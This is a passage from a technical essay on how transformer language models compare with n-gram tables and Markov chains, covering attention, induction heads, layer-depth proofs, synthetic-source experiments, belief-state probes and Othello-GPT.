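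| 1A | 0A 1/2, 1B 1/2 |

Deleting the letters from the output leaves exactly the even process, with no limit on block length. The full text is a first-order Markov chain, but what remains isn't a Markov chain of any finite order.

Chatbots can do the same on a larger scale when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. These steps can carry information past the end of the window, as long as the model keeps copying it forward. Shalizi writes that language models lack the one bit of persistent state that the even process requires. This is true of a model that writes only the sequence itself, but a model that can also write notes can store that bit in them.

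Transformers also benefit from writing down intermediate results because each run of the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do one after another. Writing a token and running the network again adds more steps. For parity, the model can write the running answer after each symbol, so the next update needs only that answer and one new symbol. According to *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025), a one-layer transformer can't recognise parity in a single pass, but training it on worked steps provably produces one that can solve the problem step by step.

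Yang and colleagues recount a much more general theorem, which Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021. A transformer that may write a polynomial number of steps before answering can recognise every language in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved another version and observed that such transformers can recognise nothing outside P. These transformers use an idealised form of attention and have no fixed window, so they can attend to everything they have written.

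The theorems also assume that every step is correct. Suppose a model updates its running parity wrongly 0.1 percent of the time. Two errors cancel, so the answer after n updates is right with probability $(1 + 0.998^n)/2$. That is 91 percent after 100 updates but only 57 percent after 1,000, not much better than guessing.

With unlimited memory, even a model with a small fixed window can be part of a universal computer, one that can run any program. A Turing machine consists of a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. At each step, the rules determine what the machine writes, which way it moves and its next state, based only on its current state and the symbol in one cell of the tape. If a language model can follow the rules of a universal Turing machine without error, and an ordinary program stores the tape and shows the model one cell at a time, the combined system can compute anything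 a computer can.

The language model contributes very little to this, though. Some universal Turing machines have only a few dozen rules, so a lookup table with a few dozen rows could replace the model. Universality therefore gives no reason to think that a transformer differs in kind from a table.

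## Small transformers taken apart: embeddings, attention and layers

One way to find out what each part of a transformer contributes is to start with a model that is barely more than a table of word pairs and add embeddings, attention and further layers one at a time. Theorems about what a transformer could compute don't show how much each part contributes.

### Embeddings

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, wanted each training sentence to count as evidence for similar sentences too, which a table of counts doesn't allow. Training a model on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should make it assign a higher probability to "A dog was running in a room", although the two sentences share only the word "in".

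Their network learned an embedding for each word, a vector of 30 to 100 numbers. To predict the next word, it joined the embeddings of the preceding few words end to end and passed them through a small neural network ending in a softmax. A small change in the embeddings makes only a small change in the output, so what the network learns about one word carries over to words with similar embeddings.

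On the Brown corpus, about a million words of varied English, the best n-gram model had a perplexity of 312 and the network had 276. Averaging the network's predictions with those of a trigram model lowered this to 252. The gap was smaller on 14 million words of Associated Press news, where the best n-gram model had 117 and the averaged model had 109. The network also gained more from extra context. In one comparison on the Brown corpus, using four preceding words instead of two lowered its perplexity from 293 to 279, while a standard n-gram model went from 323 to 321.

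This network had no attention and used at most the previous five words as context. It was an order-k Markov model with a small k, and it still outperformed the count-based models of its day.

An even simpler model can share evidence between words. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky used two sentences to argue against statistical models of grammar:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

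Chomsky assumed that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. He concluded that a statistical model would have to reject both on the same grounds, although only the first is grammatical. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, replied that this follows only if a model gives zero probability to everything it hasn't seen, which is true of raw counts but not of other statistical models. Pereira trained a bigram model with 16 hidden word classes on newspaper text, and it gave the first sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the second.

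The model is the one that Saul and Pereira, in *Aggregate and mixed-order Markov models for statistical language processing*, described in 1997. It replaces the table of word pairs with two smaller tables:

$P(w_2 \mid w_1) = \sum_c P(c \mid w_1)\, P(w_2 \mid c)$

The current word gives a probability for each class $c$, and each class gives a probability for every possible next word. The training algorithm finds the classes that best predict the text, without anyone labeling them. In a version with 32 classes, it grouped "can", "could", "may", "should", "will" and "would" together.

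Suppose a text contains "the dog", "the cat" and "a dog" once each, but never "a cat". A count table gives "cat" a probability of zero after "a". If "the" and "a" belong to the same class, the model pools their counts, and "cat" gets 1/3 after either of them. "The" still gets zero after "a", because it never followed either word. Add-one smoothing can't distinguish "a cat" from "a the", which is why it raised "I green" as much as "I like" in the Sam corpus. Similarly, "green ideas" presumably gets its probability from other adjectives that come before nouns in newspapers, while "ideas green" has few counterparts.

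Pooling words into classes makes the model smaller but less precise. With a vocabulary of 60,000 words, a model with 32 classes needs 3.8 million numbers, compared with 3.6 billion for a full table of pairs. Saul and Pereira found that the class model assigned a probability above zero to every pair in 13 million words of fresh text, whereas a plain bigram table assigned zero probability to 4.5 percent of the words. But the table predicted the training text better, with a perplexity of 124 compared with 279 for the class model.

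Chomsky's pair is an easy test. *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, 2018) reports that a trigram model without hidden classes also prefers the grammatical sentence, though only by a factor of about 38. The paper also compares a trigram model and a recurrent network with people's ratings of sentences from linguistics articles and a textbook, and of all 120 orderings of Chomsky's five words. The models explained only 13 to 31 percent of the gradation in the ratings.

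Pereira's model is a first-order Markov chain, so one could write out its full transition table. It still assigns higher probability to plausible new word combinations than to implausible ones. A language model's ability to handle a sentence nobody has written before is therefore evidence that it isn't a raw table of counts, but not evidence that it needed attention or many layers.

### Attention

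The models so far look back at most a few words, while attention can reach any earlier position in the window. Let $x_1, \dots, x_t$ be the vectors for the tokens up to the present one. An attention head computes

$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,i}\, W_V x_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \dfrac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} e^{s_{t,j}}}, \qquad s_{t,i} = \dfrac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_i)}{\sqrt{d}}$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors being compared and training sets the three matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The vector $W_Q x_t$ is called the query, $W_K x_i$ the key and $W_V x_i$ the value. The head compares the query at the present position with the key at every position up to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values with those weights. In "The trophy fell because it", suppose that at "it" the score is 3 for "trophy" and 0 for the other four words. "Trophy" then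 gets 83 percent of the weight and each of the others about 4 percent.

Shalizi's comparison of attention with kernel smoothing rests on this formula, which E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each published in 1964. If a statistician uses it to estimate the price of a house from the prices of others, the house with the unknown price is the query, the other houses are the keys and their prices are the values. The kernel function measures how similar two houses are. A layer usually has several heads, which amounts to running several smoothers with different kernels and combining the results. Shalizi credits Tsai and colleagues with publishing the comparison first, in 2019. He dislikes the name "attention" because human attention is selective, whereas this formula gives some weight to everything.

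The formulas are exactly equivalent, but two features of a transformer make the equivalence less deflating. A statistician's known examples normally come from data collected beforehand, while attention averages over the tokens of the current text, so the averages change with every prompt even though the network's weights stay the same. Training also sets $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately, so two tokens can score highly without being alike, for example because one is a noun and the other a pronoun that might refer to it, or because one comes just before the other.

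Some language models before the transformer could also select which earlier words to use. Saul and Pereira built a second kind of model that starts at the previous word and, with a probability that depends on that word, predicts the next word from it alone. Otherwise it moves back one more word and repeats the choice. In training, the model learned to skip words such as "of" and "and", which are little help in predicting the next word, and to rely on words with more content. When it could choose from up to four words, the share of words in unseen text that got zero probability fell from 4.5 to 0.4 percent. However, each of these choices depends on a single earlier word, while an attention score depends on two tokens together, so the same earlier word can matter a great deal at "it" and hardly at all at "because".

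### No layers, then one

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) multiplied out the weights of very small transformers to work out what the models compute. To keep the mathematics manageable, they left out the feed-forward blocks, the small networks that normally follow attention in each layer.

With no layers, the model converts the current token into an embedding, then converts that embedding directly into scores for the next token. No information can move between positions, so the model can at best match the bigram probabilities. It is a bigram table compressed into two smaller matrices, much like Pereira's. Larger transformers also have this direct path, which seems to help with pairs that no general rule would predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

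Adding one attention layer lets earlier tokens affect the prediction. Elhage and colleagues describe the result as a bigram model plus many skip-trigrams, which are patterns of the form "A … B, then C". If A occurred anywhere earlier and B is the present token, the model raises or lowers the probability of C. For example, "Israel … K" makes "nes" more likely, as in "Knesset". For each attention head, one matrix determines how strongly the present token attends to each possible earlier token, and another determines which next tokens an earlier token makes more likely. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries when written out in full, and the researchers could look up individual patterns in them.

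In the most closely examined model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, making tokens that had appeared earlier more likely to appear again where they would fit. This is a crude form of in-context learning, which means adapting predictions to patterns in the prompt without changing the weights.

The split into two matrices produces a characteristic error. A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. How strongly the head attends to "keep" depends on whether the current token is "in" or "at", but what it then adds to the scores depends only on "keep", so it promotes both "mind" and "bay" in either case. Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind. A full table of three-word patterns wouldn't make them, because it would have a separate entry for each combination. The one-layer model therefore resembles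 a compressed lookup table, with errors caused by the compression.

The skip-trigram description is only approximate. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when one token gets more attention the others get less, and each token's effect depends on what else is in the text. Elhage and colleagues mention this dependence in a note, and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris later argued that it lets one-layer models do things that no set of skip-trigrams can.

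Skip-trigrams alone cannot reproduce even a simple made-up code. Each line of the code has "hot" or "cold", then "red" or "blue", then a colon. The next word is "yes" after "hot red" and "cold blue", and "no" after "hot blue" and "cold red". With skip-trigrams, each earlier word adds a fixed number of points for or against "yes". To predict every line correctly, the points must total more than zero for "hot red" and for "cold blue", and less than zero for "hot blue" and for "cold red". But the two "yes" lines together contain the same four words as the two "no" lines, so both pairs must have the same combined total, which cannot be both positive and negative.

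Two attention heads can solve it. The first attends almost entirely to "cold" if that word is present, and then adds nothing to the scores. If "cold" is absent, it attends to the color instead, and raises the score of "yes" for "red" and "no" for "blue". The second head is switched off by "hot" in the same way, and otherwise raises the score of "no" for "red" and "yes" for "blue".

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) cites Shlegeris's argument and offers a trained example. Each sequence has two different names followed by a repeat of one of them, and the model must produce the other name. A one-layer model with one head split its prediction evenly between the two names, while one with two heads got every sequence right. But the example is weaker than it looks, because skip-trigrams that take account of position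 could do this task. A rule that adds a point for a name in either of the first two places and subtracts one for the name in the third gives the right answer every time.

### Two layers and an invented name

In transformers with two attention layers, Elhage and colleagues found a mechanism they named the induction head. It locates an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will come next. It relies on a first-layer head that attends to the previous token.

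Suppose a story introduces a Dr Quenlow, whose name the author has just made up and the tokenizer splits into "Quen" and "low". The text so far is "Dr Quenlow sat. Then Dr Quen", and the model has to finish the name. At each position, the first-layer head adds a record of the preceding token to the list of numbers there:

| Position | Token | Record added by the first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dr | (none) |
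| 2 | Quen | Dr |
| 3 | low | Quen |
| 4 | sat | low |
| 5 | . | sat |
| 6 | Then | . |
| 7 | Dr | Then |
| 8 | Quen | Dr |

At position 8, the second-layer head forms its query from the current token, "Quen", and its keys from the records in the right-hand column, so the best match is position 3. The head puts most of its weight there and copies that position's own token into the prediction. This raises the score for "low", and the model completes the name.

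A single layer has trouble with this because its heads compare tokens before any information has passed between positions. At position 8, a first-layer head can find the earlier "Quen" at position 2, but "low" is at position 3, and nothing there yet connects it with "Quen". The first layer has to add that connection before a later layer can use it.

A count table fixed before the story was written can't learn the name from it. A bigram table's row for "Quen" reflects whatever followed those letters in the training text, perhaps "tin" in "Quentin", and doesn't change when Dr Quenlow enters the story. To contain the right answer, a table with longer contexts would need a separate entry for each text that might introduce such a name, whereas the induction head uses one rule for all of them.

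To test whether the heads follow this rule, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that the patterns of ordinary English could not help. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the present one in an earlier repetition. The weights also fit the rule, since the relevant matrices match a token with itself and copy the token the head attends to. The researchers later found a software bug that had hidden some of the connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also used a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so the mechanism in that model was more complicated than the one traced here. The link to the previous-token head remained.

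Elhage and colleagues write that two-layer models become "much more like a computer program running an algorithm" than the lookup tables of the one-layer model. The contrast is fair, but the algorithm, which is carried out by induction heads, is very close to building a bigram table from the prompt. It finds what followed a token earlier in the text and predicts it again. An ordinary program could do the same by counting pairs of tokens in the prompt. So induction heads show that a transformer isn't limited to statistics stored in training, but they don't show that it does more than count.

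### How many layers the task needs

Induction heads have been found only in models with at least two layers, but training might have missed a one-layer solution. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a lower bound on the size of any such solution. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of length $m$ and $p$ bits of precision solves the task for every sequence of $n$ tokens, then $h \times m \times p$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a constant number of heads, vectors of constant length and a precision that grows with $\log n$, as long as the vocabulary is no larger than $n$. A one-layer solution must therefore be exponentially larger than a two-layer one.

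The proof uses sequences such as 0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **1** ?. The bold digits are data, and each follows a marker. One of these markers is a question mark and the rest are 0. At the final question mark, the model has to output the digit that followed the earlier question mark, which is 1 here. In a single layer, each data digit contributes to the attention average only through its own value and position, so the combined contribution of all the data digits is the same wherever the earlier question mark is. But the model has to be able to recover any one of the digits, depending on where that question mark is, so the combined contribution has to hold all of them. It can hold a number of bits proportional to $h \times m \times p$, and the number of data digits grows with $n$.

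The proof allows any computation on each token before the attention step and on the result afterwards, so adding a feed-forward block at either end wouldn't help. But the result is about how the required model size grows with the window, and it doesn't rule out a wide one-layer model for an ordinary window. A layer with 12 heads, vectors of length 768 and 16-bit numbers has $h \times m \times p = 147,456$, far more than a window of a few thousand tokens. Training is a separate obstacle. Sanford and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Bietti and colleagues in which one-layer models were hard to train on a version of the task, but two-layer models could learn it.

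To predict an order-k Markov chain it was not trained on, a model should find the earlier places in the prompt where the last k tokens occurred and count which tokens came next. In the simplest case, k is 1 and the model matches a single token. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each can do this for any k. Earlier constructions needed either a third layer or a number of heads that grew with k.

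The first head stores the k preceding tokens at each position as a single weighted sum, in which each token has three times the weight of the one after it. For k = 3, the weights are 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13, from nearest to furthest. If one of the three tokens is *a* and the other two are *b*, the share of *a* in the sum depends on its position, so the sum preserves the order of the tokens. A feed-forward block then computes the same kind of sum for the k tokens ending at the current position. The second head compares this sum with the stored ones, puts nearly all its weight on the exact matches and averages the tokens it finds there. This average is almost exactly the proportion that a count table built from the prompt would give.

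Two layers are enough for any k, but the numbers inside the network need more digits as k grows. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. The researchers proved a result about training only for first-order chains, in a simplified model with most of its weights already set to good values. Experiments are needed to find out what larger sets of trained models do on random Markov chains.

Other tasks seem to need more layers. In the sequence *baebcabebdea*, the last letter is *a*. The previous *a* was followed by *b*, so an induction head predicts *b*. A two-hop version goes from that *b* to the one before it, which was followed by *c*, so the answer is *c*. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky introduced these chained lookups in another paper, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024). If a conjecture about parallel computing holds, the number of layers that a transformer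 of limited width needs grows with the logarithm of the number of hops.

These results make the defenders' appeal to layers more concrete. A second layer lets a model use one general rule where a one-layer model would need to grow with the text. The results don't support the broader claim that any model with attention must be more than a lookup table, because Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models have attention and are nearly lookup tables.

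### Feed-forward blocks and larger models

A feed-forward block works on one position at a time. A model with such blocks but no attention would still make bigram predictions, based only on the current token. But after an attention layer, the list at each position contains information from several tokens, and a feed-forward block can respond to combinations of them.

The feed-forward block could, for example, correct the confusion between "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose a unit in the block receives 1 when the attention head has brought in "keep" and another 1 when the current token is "at", and becomes active only when the total exceeds 1.5. It can then promote "bay" after "keep … at" but not after "keep … in". In the two-layer construction for Markov chains, the feed-forward block takes the place of an additional attention head.

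The same property makes these blocks harder to analyse. With the attention weights held fixed, Elhage and colleagues could expand an attention-only model's output scores into a sum of separate paths from the input tokens. A unit that switches on above a threshold prevents this expansion, because its response to two inputs together isn't the sum of its responses to each. In 2021 they had little success explaining individual units, apart from some near the start of the network that responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

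Larger models also have many more ways to combine attention heads. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and any head can use the output of heads in earlier layers. The number of possible two-head combinations grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of three-head combinations with the cube. In models only slightly larger than the toy ones, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied grammatical properties such as gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form. They also reported that large language models form many induction heads, which again depend on heads that attend to the previous token.

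The same mechanism can appear in a large model without explaining most of what the model does. Feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads work on the output of those blocks. The researchers therefore estimated that the methods that worked on their toy models could account for less than a third of a full transformer's parameters.

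## Experiments with sequences whose source is known

Nobody knows the true probability of each next word in a newspaper article, so it is hard to tell how close a language model comes to the best possible prediction, or what method it uses. Researchers therefore train networks on artificial sequences whose source they designed, which lets them calculate the ideal prediction at every position. They can also calculate what cruder methods would predict, such as a count table or a rule based on the last few symbols, and see which of these predictions the network matches.

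### Data from n-gram models

If a transformer were just a count-based n-gram model, the two should do about equally well on data that an n-gram model generated. Svete, Borenstein and colleagues tested this with randomly generated n-gram models in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024). They sampled 50,000 training strings, averaging about 40 symbols, from each n-gram model and trained transformers and several other models on them.

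For some sources, a program drew the next-symbol probabilities independently for each context, so what followed one context gave no information about what followed another. In other sources, the contexts shared parameters. Each symbol had a vector of 16 random numbers, and a single matrix turned the vectors of the preceding symbols into scores for the next one, so similar contexts had similar continuations.

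The table shows how far each model's probabilities are from the true ones on fresh strings, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Zero is a perfect fit. The neural n-gram model is a small network without attention, like the one Bengio and colleagues built in 2003.

| Source | Smoothed counts | Neural n-gram | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary 6-gram, 8 symbols | 3.0 | 60.9 | 67.1 |
| Arbitrary 6-gram, 16 symbols | 50.4 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
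| Shared 6-gram, 8 symbols | 2.4 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Shared 8-gram, 64 symbols | 25.7 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Shared 12-gram, 256 symbols | 89.9 | 11.2 | 34.0 |

With 8 symbols, there are 8^5 = 32,768 contexts of five symbols. The training text has about 2 million symbols, so a count table gets about 60 examples per context. With 16 symbols, it gets only about two per context, and its predictions become much worse. The transformer did worse than the count table in both cases. An earlier proof showed that transformers with a sparse form of attention can represent any n-gram model exactly, so the difficulty seems to be in learning these sources from data.

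When contexts shared parameters, counting still beat the transformer on the 4-gram and 6-gram sources, but the transformer won on the 8-gram and 12-gram ones. A transformer therefore does better than counting when contexts are too numerous to count but resemble each other. The neural n-gram model beat the transformer on all of these sources, so the advantage over counting didn't depend on attention. Attention may even be a handicap here, since a transformer has to learn which positions matter, while the neural n-gram model always uses the last few.

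### Counting in the prompt

Each of those sources stayed the same throughout training, so a network could store the source's probabilities in its weights. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) used a new random Markov chain, with two or three states, for every training sequence. The network therefore could not store the chain's probabilities in its weights and had to work them out from the sequence itself.

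For chains whose transition probabilities are drawn uniformly, the best estimate of the probability that state $j$ follows state $i$ is, apart from a small correction for the first symbol,

$P(j \mid i) = \dfrac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$ in the sequence so far, $N_i$ is the number of times anything has followed $i$, and $k$ is the number of states. This is a bigram table with add-one smoothing, built from the prompt. If 0 has been followed by 1 three times and by 0 once, the estimate for another 1 is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3.

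Two-layer transformers reached nearly this accuracy in stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. Then they used each symbol's frequency in the prompt, ignoring the order. After a long period of little improvement, the error fell sharply and the predictions came to match the bigram formula. By then the attention patterns in the two layers were those of an induction head. One-layer transformers never reached this last stage.

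The simpler method, predicting from overall frequencies, seems to have slowed the networks' learning. They learned to use bigrams much faster when Edelman and colleagues trained them on chains where those frequencies were no help. On data from random trigram models, transformers with three heads per layer went through four stages, and in each of the last two they used one more symbol of context than in the stage before.

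These networks learned to count, which was the best method for the sources they were trained on. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used sources for which a better method exists. The sources were randomly generated finite automata with 4 to 12 states. In each state, one to four symbols could come next, with equal probability, and each symbol led to a particular new state. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and the tests used automata that were absent from the network's training data. A perfect learner would work out the automaton from the strings and keep track of its state.

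To compare methods, they measured the total variation distance between predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that have no outcome in common. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time are 0.2 apart. The distances from the predictions of a 12-layer transformer were:

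| Other predictor | Distance from the transformer |
|---|---|
| Learned reweighting of n-gram frequencies | 0.16 |
| 3-gram counts from the prompt | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch, a classical algorithm that tries to infer the automaton | 0.31 |
| The true automaton | 0.36 |

The closest match is a small neural network whose only inputs are three sets of frequencies from the prompt: how often each symbol has occurred, how often it has followed the last symbol, and how often it has followed the last two symbols. A two-layer transformer was closer to a 2-gram model (0.20) than to a 3-gram model (0.25).

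The distance of 0.36 from the truth overstates the transformer's error because it covers only the first 100 symbols of each sequence, when the prompt contains just a few strings and even an ideal learner would be unsure which automaton produced them. Over whole test sequences, which average 382 symbols, a transformer trained on the same 2,500 examples was 0.20 from the true automaton. With enough training data, transformers also predicted more accurately than plain n-gram counts. So the result is good evidence that these networks rely on short-range counts early in a prompt, but it doesn't establish that they still do after several hundred symbols.

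The attention patterns support the same conclusion. In an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer, two early heads attended to the previous token, and a head in the fifth layer attended to symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the two most recent symbols. That head did not favour symbols that the automaton had produced earlier from its current state, although one would expect it to if the network were tracking the state.

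Akyürek and colleagues then built heads of this kind into other designs. RetNet, a network with a recurrent form of attention that needs less computation, had been 0.39 from the true automaton. Adding heads that match one, two and three preceding symbols reduced the distance to 0.22, close to the transformer's. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between predictions, because it shows that adding n-gram matching is enough to produce most of the transformer's advantage over RetNet.

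### Reading the hidden state

The same transformers also contained information about the automaton's state. Akyürek and colleagues found it with a probe, a small model trained to recover some quantity from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. They trained the probe to predict, from the activations at two positions, whether the automaton had been in the same state at both. The probe did better on transformers than on other designs. This is consistent with the n-gram account, because the last few symbols often narrow down the state and a probe can use them.

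Sources with hidden states allow a more exact test. In a hidden Markov model, the states form a Markov chain, but an observer sees only the symbols they produce. The even process is one example. An observer who knows the rules but can't see the state can still keep a probability for each state and update it after every symbol. These probabilities are called the belief state. If $\eta$ is the present belief, written as a row of probabilities, and the next symbol is $x$, the new belief is

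$\eta' = \dfrac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$

where the entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the source, starting in state $i$, produces $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a source that repeats a simple cycle: a 0, a 1, and then a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle has these beliefs:

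| Seen so far | 0 is due | 1 is due | Random digit is due | Next symbol is 1 | Symbol after next is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

In all three cases the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so predicting it doesn't require distinguishing them. But the beliefs differ, which affects the prediction one step later. A network that discards the distinction may then have to reconstruct it from the earlier tokens.

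Shai and colleagues trained transformers on two other sources and tried to recover the belief states from the activations with linear regression. The first source has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief is a set of three probabilities, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Together, the possible beliefs form a fractal. The regression recovered the same fractal from the 64 numbers at the network's last layer. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs, pairing each with the wrong sequence, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. This makes it unlikely that the regression had forced the data into the expected shape.

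In that source, however, the next-symbol probabilities contain the same information as the beliefs. The second source produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between belief states accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the distances between the network's representations of them, while the distances between next-symbol probabilities accounted for 31 percent. The network therefore kept distinctions that it didn't need to predict the next symbol. The regression recovered the whole pattern only from the activations of all the layers together.

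These results show that the belief state can be read out, but not how the network computes it. A transformer has access to all the symbols in its window, so it could compute the belief afresh each time instead of updating the previous one. Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test for Bayesian updating. They also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the second source perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so a failed regression wouldn't prove that a network doesn't track the hidden state.

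Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found a much simpler method in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, trained on a single three-state source. The head attended mainly to a few recent symbols. The weights that turned activations into predictions almost exactly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. This is close to an n-gram method, but it adds up contributions from separate positions instead of storing an entry for each sequence of eight.

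The two findings can be reconciled for sources whose distant past has little effect on what comes next, because the last few symbols then nearly determine the belief state. A network that uses only those symbols could predict well, and a probe could still recover the belief state from it fairly accurately. Distinguishing the two accounts requires sources such as the even process, where the next symbol can depend on a symbol any distance back.

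A longer training run also suggests that networks settle on an approximation. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on the source with the fractal pattern, for ten times as many steps as in the original experiment. The errors in prediction and in the recovered beliefs both kept falling. In one network trained ten times longer still, the belief error stopped falling, rose a little and began to level off. A finite network can't compute these beliefs exactly, so this one may have been converging on a slightly different set.

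The networks so far were trained on the sources they were tested on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave ordinary open language models a prompt of 20,000 letters, all F, Q or V, generated by a hidden Markov source. They tested six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 40 sources. They designed 30 of the sources themselves, so those are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Prediction errors fell over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear probe recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

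The models' predictions were less impressive than the probe results. Within each family of sources, Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as an order-3 to order-5 Markov model of the source, though on one source it matched order 11. For most combinations of source and model, Balcells and colleagues could extract better predictions from the middle layers than the model gave as output. The high R² values also overstate how much the models had inferred. Activations from simpler control sequences, in which each letter depended on at most one earlier letter, often gave surprisingly high values too, although the real sequences gave higher ones for most sources.

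### Whether the network uses the state

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes to match. The best-known test of this kind uses the board game Othello.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours, which a list of moves such as "F4, D3" doesn't contain. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, only on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and it had no information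 about which squares were neighbours.

After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained it again without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. On the games it had never seen, the error rate was 0.02 percent.

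The C5 test rules out recall of whole games, but the network could still be using a large collection of partial rules, each covering a few squares or a few recent moves, because the later parts of a C5 game can resemble those of other games. Looking for a representation of the board inside the network tests that possibility more directly.

A probe made from a small neural network classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent. On an untrained network with the same design, the error rate was about 26 percent. Linear probes never had an error rate below 20 percent, which suggested that the trained network stored the board in a complicated form.

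Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the first linear probe failed because of the choice of labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. To tell whether the disc is black or white, a probe also needs to know whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine two facts in this way, just as fixed points for each word couldn't decode the "hot red" code. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" brought the error rate of linear probes below 10 percent. The first probe's failure therefore didn't show that the network had no simple representation of the board.

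Li and colleagues then edited the network's representation of the board. They left the list of moves unchanged and adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. Later layers could still draw on unedited information from earlier moves and undo part of the change, so the researchers repeated the edit at each following layer. The network's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. As Millière and Buckner note, this confirms that the representation has a causal role. Nanda and colleagues got the same kind of control just by adding and subtracting vectors.

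This result is hard to explain if the network is a table of move sequences, because the moves in the input hadn't changed and a table would have returned the same row. The network instead used an intermediate representation of the board, and its output followed that representation even when the representation conflicted with the actual game.

Balcells and colleagues tried a similar edit on language models given letters from hidden Markov sources. They replaced the activations at the last ten positions with ones that encoded a different belief. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the predictions moved close to those the new belief implied. Inserting an unrelated belief didn't have this effect. In many models, edits in early layers faded as later layers restored the original information, much as in Othello-GPT.

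Their result is weaker than the Othello one in one respect, because a belief state determines the next-letter probabilities and the edit might have worked simply by inserting them. The researchers also made edits that left those probabilities unchanged. These edits changed what the researchers could decode from later layers, but it remains unclear whether they affect predictions further ahead. Information can be present in a model without being used. Dai and colleagues found a clear case in language models, where some early layers carried information that fitted a known prediction method but the later computation did not use it.

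### Whether it is the right state

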